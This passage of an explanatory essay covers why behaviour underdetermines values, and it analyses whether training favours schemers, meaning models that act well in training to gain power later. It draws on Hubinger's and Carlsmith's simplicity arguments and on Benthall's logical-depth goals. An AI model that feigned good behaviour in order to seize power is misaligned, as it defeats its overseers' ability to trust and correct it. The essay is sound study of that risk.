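But physicists who only want to predict events can use either of two explanations that always give the same predictions, whereas an AI helping a person has to choose between explanations that predict the same behaviour, because each would lead it to act differently. A human brain may also have no single part that works like the scoring rule in a chess program, in which case the shortest program for a person's behaviour might not contain a planner and a reward. The conjecture is therefore more convincing for people than for chess programs.

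Even if the critics are right, the person's true values and their exact opposite might differ in complexity by only a few bits. With a gap of 10 bits, a simplicity prior would favour the true values by about 1,000 to 1, which is not very reassuring for a decision that affects everyone.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

Behaviour alone can't give us a unique answer, so we also have to assume something about the planner or the reward. People must already share some assumptions of this kind, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

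Knowing the planner removes most of the ambiguity but not all of it. Suppose we know how an agent plans, and it chooses with some randomness among three actions in each of ten situations. There are 30 unknown rewards, but the agent's behaviour gives us only 20 independent numbers, because the probabilities of the three actions in each situation add up to 1. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that we therefore need one extra restriction for each situation, such as a known reward for one of the actions.

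*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result. If r is a possible reward, then so is

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

Here, s is the current situation, a is the action, s′ is the next situation and β is how much the agent values the future compared with the present. Φ can assign any number to each situation. An agent that moves to a situation with a high Φ gains a bonus and loses it on leaving, so its behaviour stays the same.

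This matters for goal complexity because we can make Φ as complicated as we like. Even if we know the planner, behaviour does not determine how many bits it takes to describe the reward. At best, we could look for the shortest reward that fits the behaviour.

Sometimes we know the reward and can learn about the planner instead. A tennis player who is serving presumably wants to win, so *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats a win as a reward of 1 and uses the player's choices to study the player's beliefs. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier work that used tasks with known rewards to estimate aspects of people's behavior, such as how random their choices are. These estimates can help with new tasks if people make similar mistakes there.

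Another option is to assume the mistakes take a particular form. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) assumes that people plan using a picture of their surroundings that leaves some things out. It then looks for the attention biases that make the observed actions most probable. If somebody's mistakes have a different cause, the method could attribute them to the wrong bias.

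We could also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a full house and decides to match Bob's bet. Only one hand would beat hers, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice might want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she might be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and think his confidence means he will. The two goals are opposites, but both explain her decision.

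If we could read Alice's thoughts as a program, we could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she matched the bet because she expected to win or to lose. This works only if we know what the parts of the program represent. The approach is more practical for an AI than for a person because developers can read every weight of a neural network, but they still have to work out what the weights represent.

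### Why training might favour schemers

Knowing how training selects models might help a developer predict a model's goal, even if they can't read it. One worry is that training favours simple goals and therefore schemers, meaning models that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. Four kinds of model could do well in training.

| Model | What it pursues | How restricted its goal is |
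|---|---|---|
| Aligned with training | The goal developers train for | One particular goal |
| Reward seeker | Reward during training | One particular goal |
| Accidental success | A different goal that also leads to full reward | Has to produce the right behaviour in training |
| Schemer | A long-term goal that is easier to achieve with power | Almost unrestricted |

Almost any long-term goal gives a schemer a reason to behave well for now. Many more goals could therefore result from training, and some of them may be simpler than anything in the other three rows.

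The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger measures simplicity by imagining that somebody rewrites the network's algorithm in a programming language such as Python and counts the length of the code. In Hubinger's simplified analysis, the total has three parts:

complexity of model = knowledge of the world + method of planning + goal.

If the first two components are the same for every kind of model, only the goal makes a difference. The length of the goal's description is close to its Kolmogorov complexity and also depends on the choice of language. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* prefers to count how many of the network's parameters the algorithm uses, because training has a limited supply of them.

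Carlsmith estimates how many fewer parameters a schemer might need if its goal didn't include a concept such as honesty. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for 10,000 such concepts, each concept takes at most a million parameters on average, or one millionth of the network.

Even that is probably far too high, because a schemer already needs to understand honesty in order to look honest. A goal could therefore be just a pointer, an instruction to pursue something the model already represents. It isn't obvious that pointing to a complicated concept takes more parameters than pointing to a simple one.

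Suppose the model stores its concepts in a numbered list, with the simplest ones first. A pointer to number 15 takes 4 bits, and a pointer to number 125,355 takes 17. If there are 2⁵⁰ concepts (about a quadrillion), 50 bits can point to any of them. At one parameter per bit, a schemer could save at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion. None of these numbers comes from a real network, and Carlsmith doubts that we should rely much on the idea of pointers.

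Whether a 50-bit difference matters depends on why training favours simplicity. Carlsmith prefers the explanation that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other uses, which helps the model get more reward. If this is right, saving 50 parameters makes a negligible difference. But if each extra bit halves the chance that training produces a goal, a 50-bit advantage makes the simpler goal about a quadrillion times as likely. Carlsmith understands Hubinger to have something like this second explanation in mind.

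More training data might not correct the preference. Enough data can eventually outweigh the simplicity of a shortcut, because the shortcut leads to mistakes. A perfect schemer makes no mistakes in training, so no amount of training data would outweigh its simplicity.

On the other hand, a schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal, and when to stop behaving well. This reasoning takes computing time that a model with the intended goal doesn't need. Carlsmith points out that it may also require extra parameters, which Hubinger's three-part sum leaves out. Fifty bits is about six characters of ordinary program text, so even a short routine for this reasoning could cancel the saving. A model that already plans well might not need a separate routine, but it would still spend time on the planning.

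Hubinger's notion of simplicity does not count the time a model spends reasoning about how to scheme. But in a standard transformer, layers that the model needs for this reasoning may not be available for the task. If the model writes the reasoning down instead, a monitor might notice it.

The simplicity argument also implies that if training selected only for the simplest possible long-term goal, a model that had learned to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising the amount of hydrogen in the universe. Carlsmith doubts this and thinks a schemer's goal would more likely be connected to its training, such as collecting gold things in general. But if concepts that matter during training are easier to turn into goals, the intended goal has that advantage too.

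Strong selection for simplicity could also weaken the usual reason for scheming, which is to protect a goal from change. If training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones, good behaviour will not protect the model's current goal. Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals than other models, but that the difference may be very small.

### Whether goodness is more complex than competence

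A related argument from 2025 compares goodness with competence and doesn't depend on schemers. Competence in its most general form can be described briefly as considering the possible actions, finding the one that should lead to the highest score, and taking it. A description of human values probably wouldn't fit on a few pages. If a particular complicated target takes more work to hit than a simple one, making an AI good should be harder than making it capable.

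One objection is that the short description of competence leaves out the time limit. A program that checked every possible action would be too slow to be useful, and language models needed billions of weights before they seemed at all intelligent. The argument is that the simple method behind intelligence is what matters, even though practical intelligence takes a lot of resources. For a real AI, it would be fairer to compare the descriptions of competence and the goal under the same limit on computing time. Competence would then need a much longer description, and it isn't clear whether it would still be shorter than the goal's.

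Another objection is based on the idea of pointers. A capable language model has already learned a lot about what people value, so the relevant quantity is how many more bits it would need to pursue those values. That number could be small even if the values are very complex.

The amount of information is not a great obstacle by itself either. At the one bit per weight that Qiu and colleagues measured, a model with a billion weights has a code of about a billion bits, so a 1,000-byte definition of human values would add very little. It matters more whether the training data contain all the distinctions in the definition. *complexity of value* warns that the data may leave 50 of the 1,000 bytes undetermined, and that this could be enough to cause a disaster.

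Developers could also aim for something simpler than goodness, such as obedience or a willingness to accept correction. Defenders of the argument expect any worthwhile target to be more complex than competence, but they would have to support that claim separately. A target can also be simple to state but difficult to specify safely. For instance, an instruction to paint every car pink would need to keep the AI from filling the galaxy with pink cars.

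### Benthall's proposal to maximise logical depth

In 2014, Sebastian Benthall proposed a way to give a superintelligent AI a short goal without trying to list what people value. The goal would refer to human history and use logical depth to favour futures that build on that history.

Let u be a description of the universe at some future time, and let h be a description of humanity when the AI starts. D(u) is the logical depth of u. D(u/h) is its depth relative to h, meaning the running time of a near-shortest program that can use h as an input. Benthall's first formula was

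f(u) = D(u/h) / D(u).

The score is high for futures that have nothing to do with people, although it was meant to favour futures that continue the long computation carried out by evolution and human culture. If knowing h does not help to compute u at all, D(u/h) equals D(u) and the score is 1.

The formula could also give a high score to what looks like noise. Suppose the AI encrypts the results of a long computation, using random details of human history as the key. The encrypted text is indistinguishable from coin tosses without h, and therefore shallow, but it is deep given h because the shortest program then has to carry out the long computation. D(u/h) is then much larger than D(u), and the score can be far above 1.

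After criticism, Benthall reversed the role of the relative depth in *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*:

g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h).

The revised formula measures how much computing time we save by starting from h. An AI that turned everything into paperclips would score about zero, because the history of humanity would not help explain the result. Benthall expected this goal to lead to a future in which humanity survived, but not to the best possible future.

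Commenters on *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2* thought the AI would find another way to use h. One predicted that it would repeatedly run h through a hash function, which scrambles data into a random-looking string, and fill the universe with the results. People would know that the strings came from human history, but nothing they valued would be left.

The formula can't exclude such a future. As in the proof of the slow growth law, we can compute h first and then use it to get u, so D(u) is at most about D(h) + D(u/h), ignoring complications with the significance level. The score therefore can't be much higher than D(h), and several very different futures could reach that limit. The table uses invented running times, with D(h) equal to 1,000.

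| Future | D(u) | D(u/h) | First formula | Revised formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human civilisation continues | 1,500 | 500 | 0.33 | 1,000 |
| Only an exact record of humanity remains | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Repeated hashes of that record | 5,000 | 4,000 | 0.8 | 1,000 |
| A long computation unrelated to people | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 0 |

The revised formula cannot distinguish a flourishing civilisation from a hard drive that holds a complete record of a dead one.

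The choice of computer also causes problems. Brains are inefficient computers, so a near-shortest program might reach the same result without simulating them, and keeping people alive would then add nothing to the formula's value. Benthall suggested measuring depth on a machine that simulates physics, so that no program could bypass physical processes. But a simulated world can contain simulated computers, and these might still do the work faster than people could. Benthall accepted that more efficient hardware might replace human brains, as long as it preserved the process the brains carried out.

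Somebody also has to write the description h. Benthall thought it could include anything that might matter, so nobody would have to decide in advance what is essential about humanity. A commenter replied that a developer with such a description could tell the AI to preserve what it describes, without using logical depth. Another argued that we could only be sure of including everything important by including everything unimportant too. Logical depth is also uncomputable, so a real AI would need an approximation, which might have unexpected solutions of its own.

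Delahaye and Vidal apply a similar idea beyond AI in *Universal ethics*. They argue that organised complexity, as measured by logical depth, is valuable in itself, and that we should preserve it, increase it and encourage others to do the same. This gives a reason to protect a rainforest or a library. But logical depth depends only on how long something takes to compute, so a history full of suffering could score as highly as a happy one.
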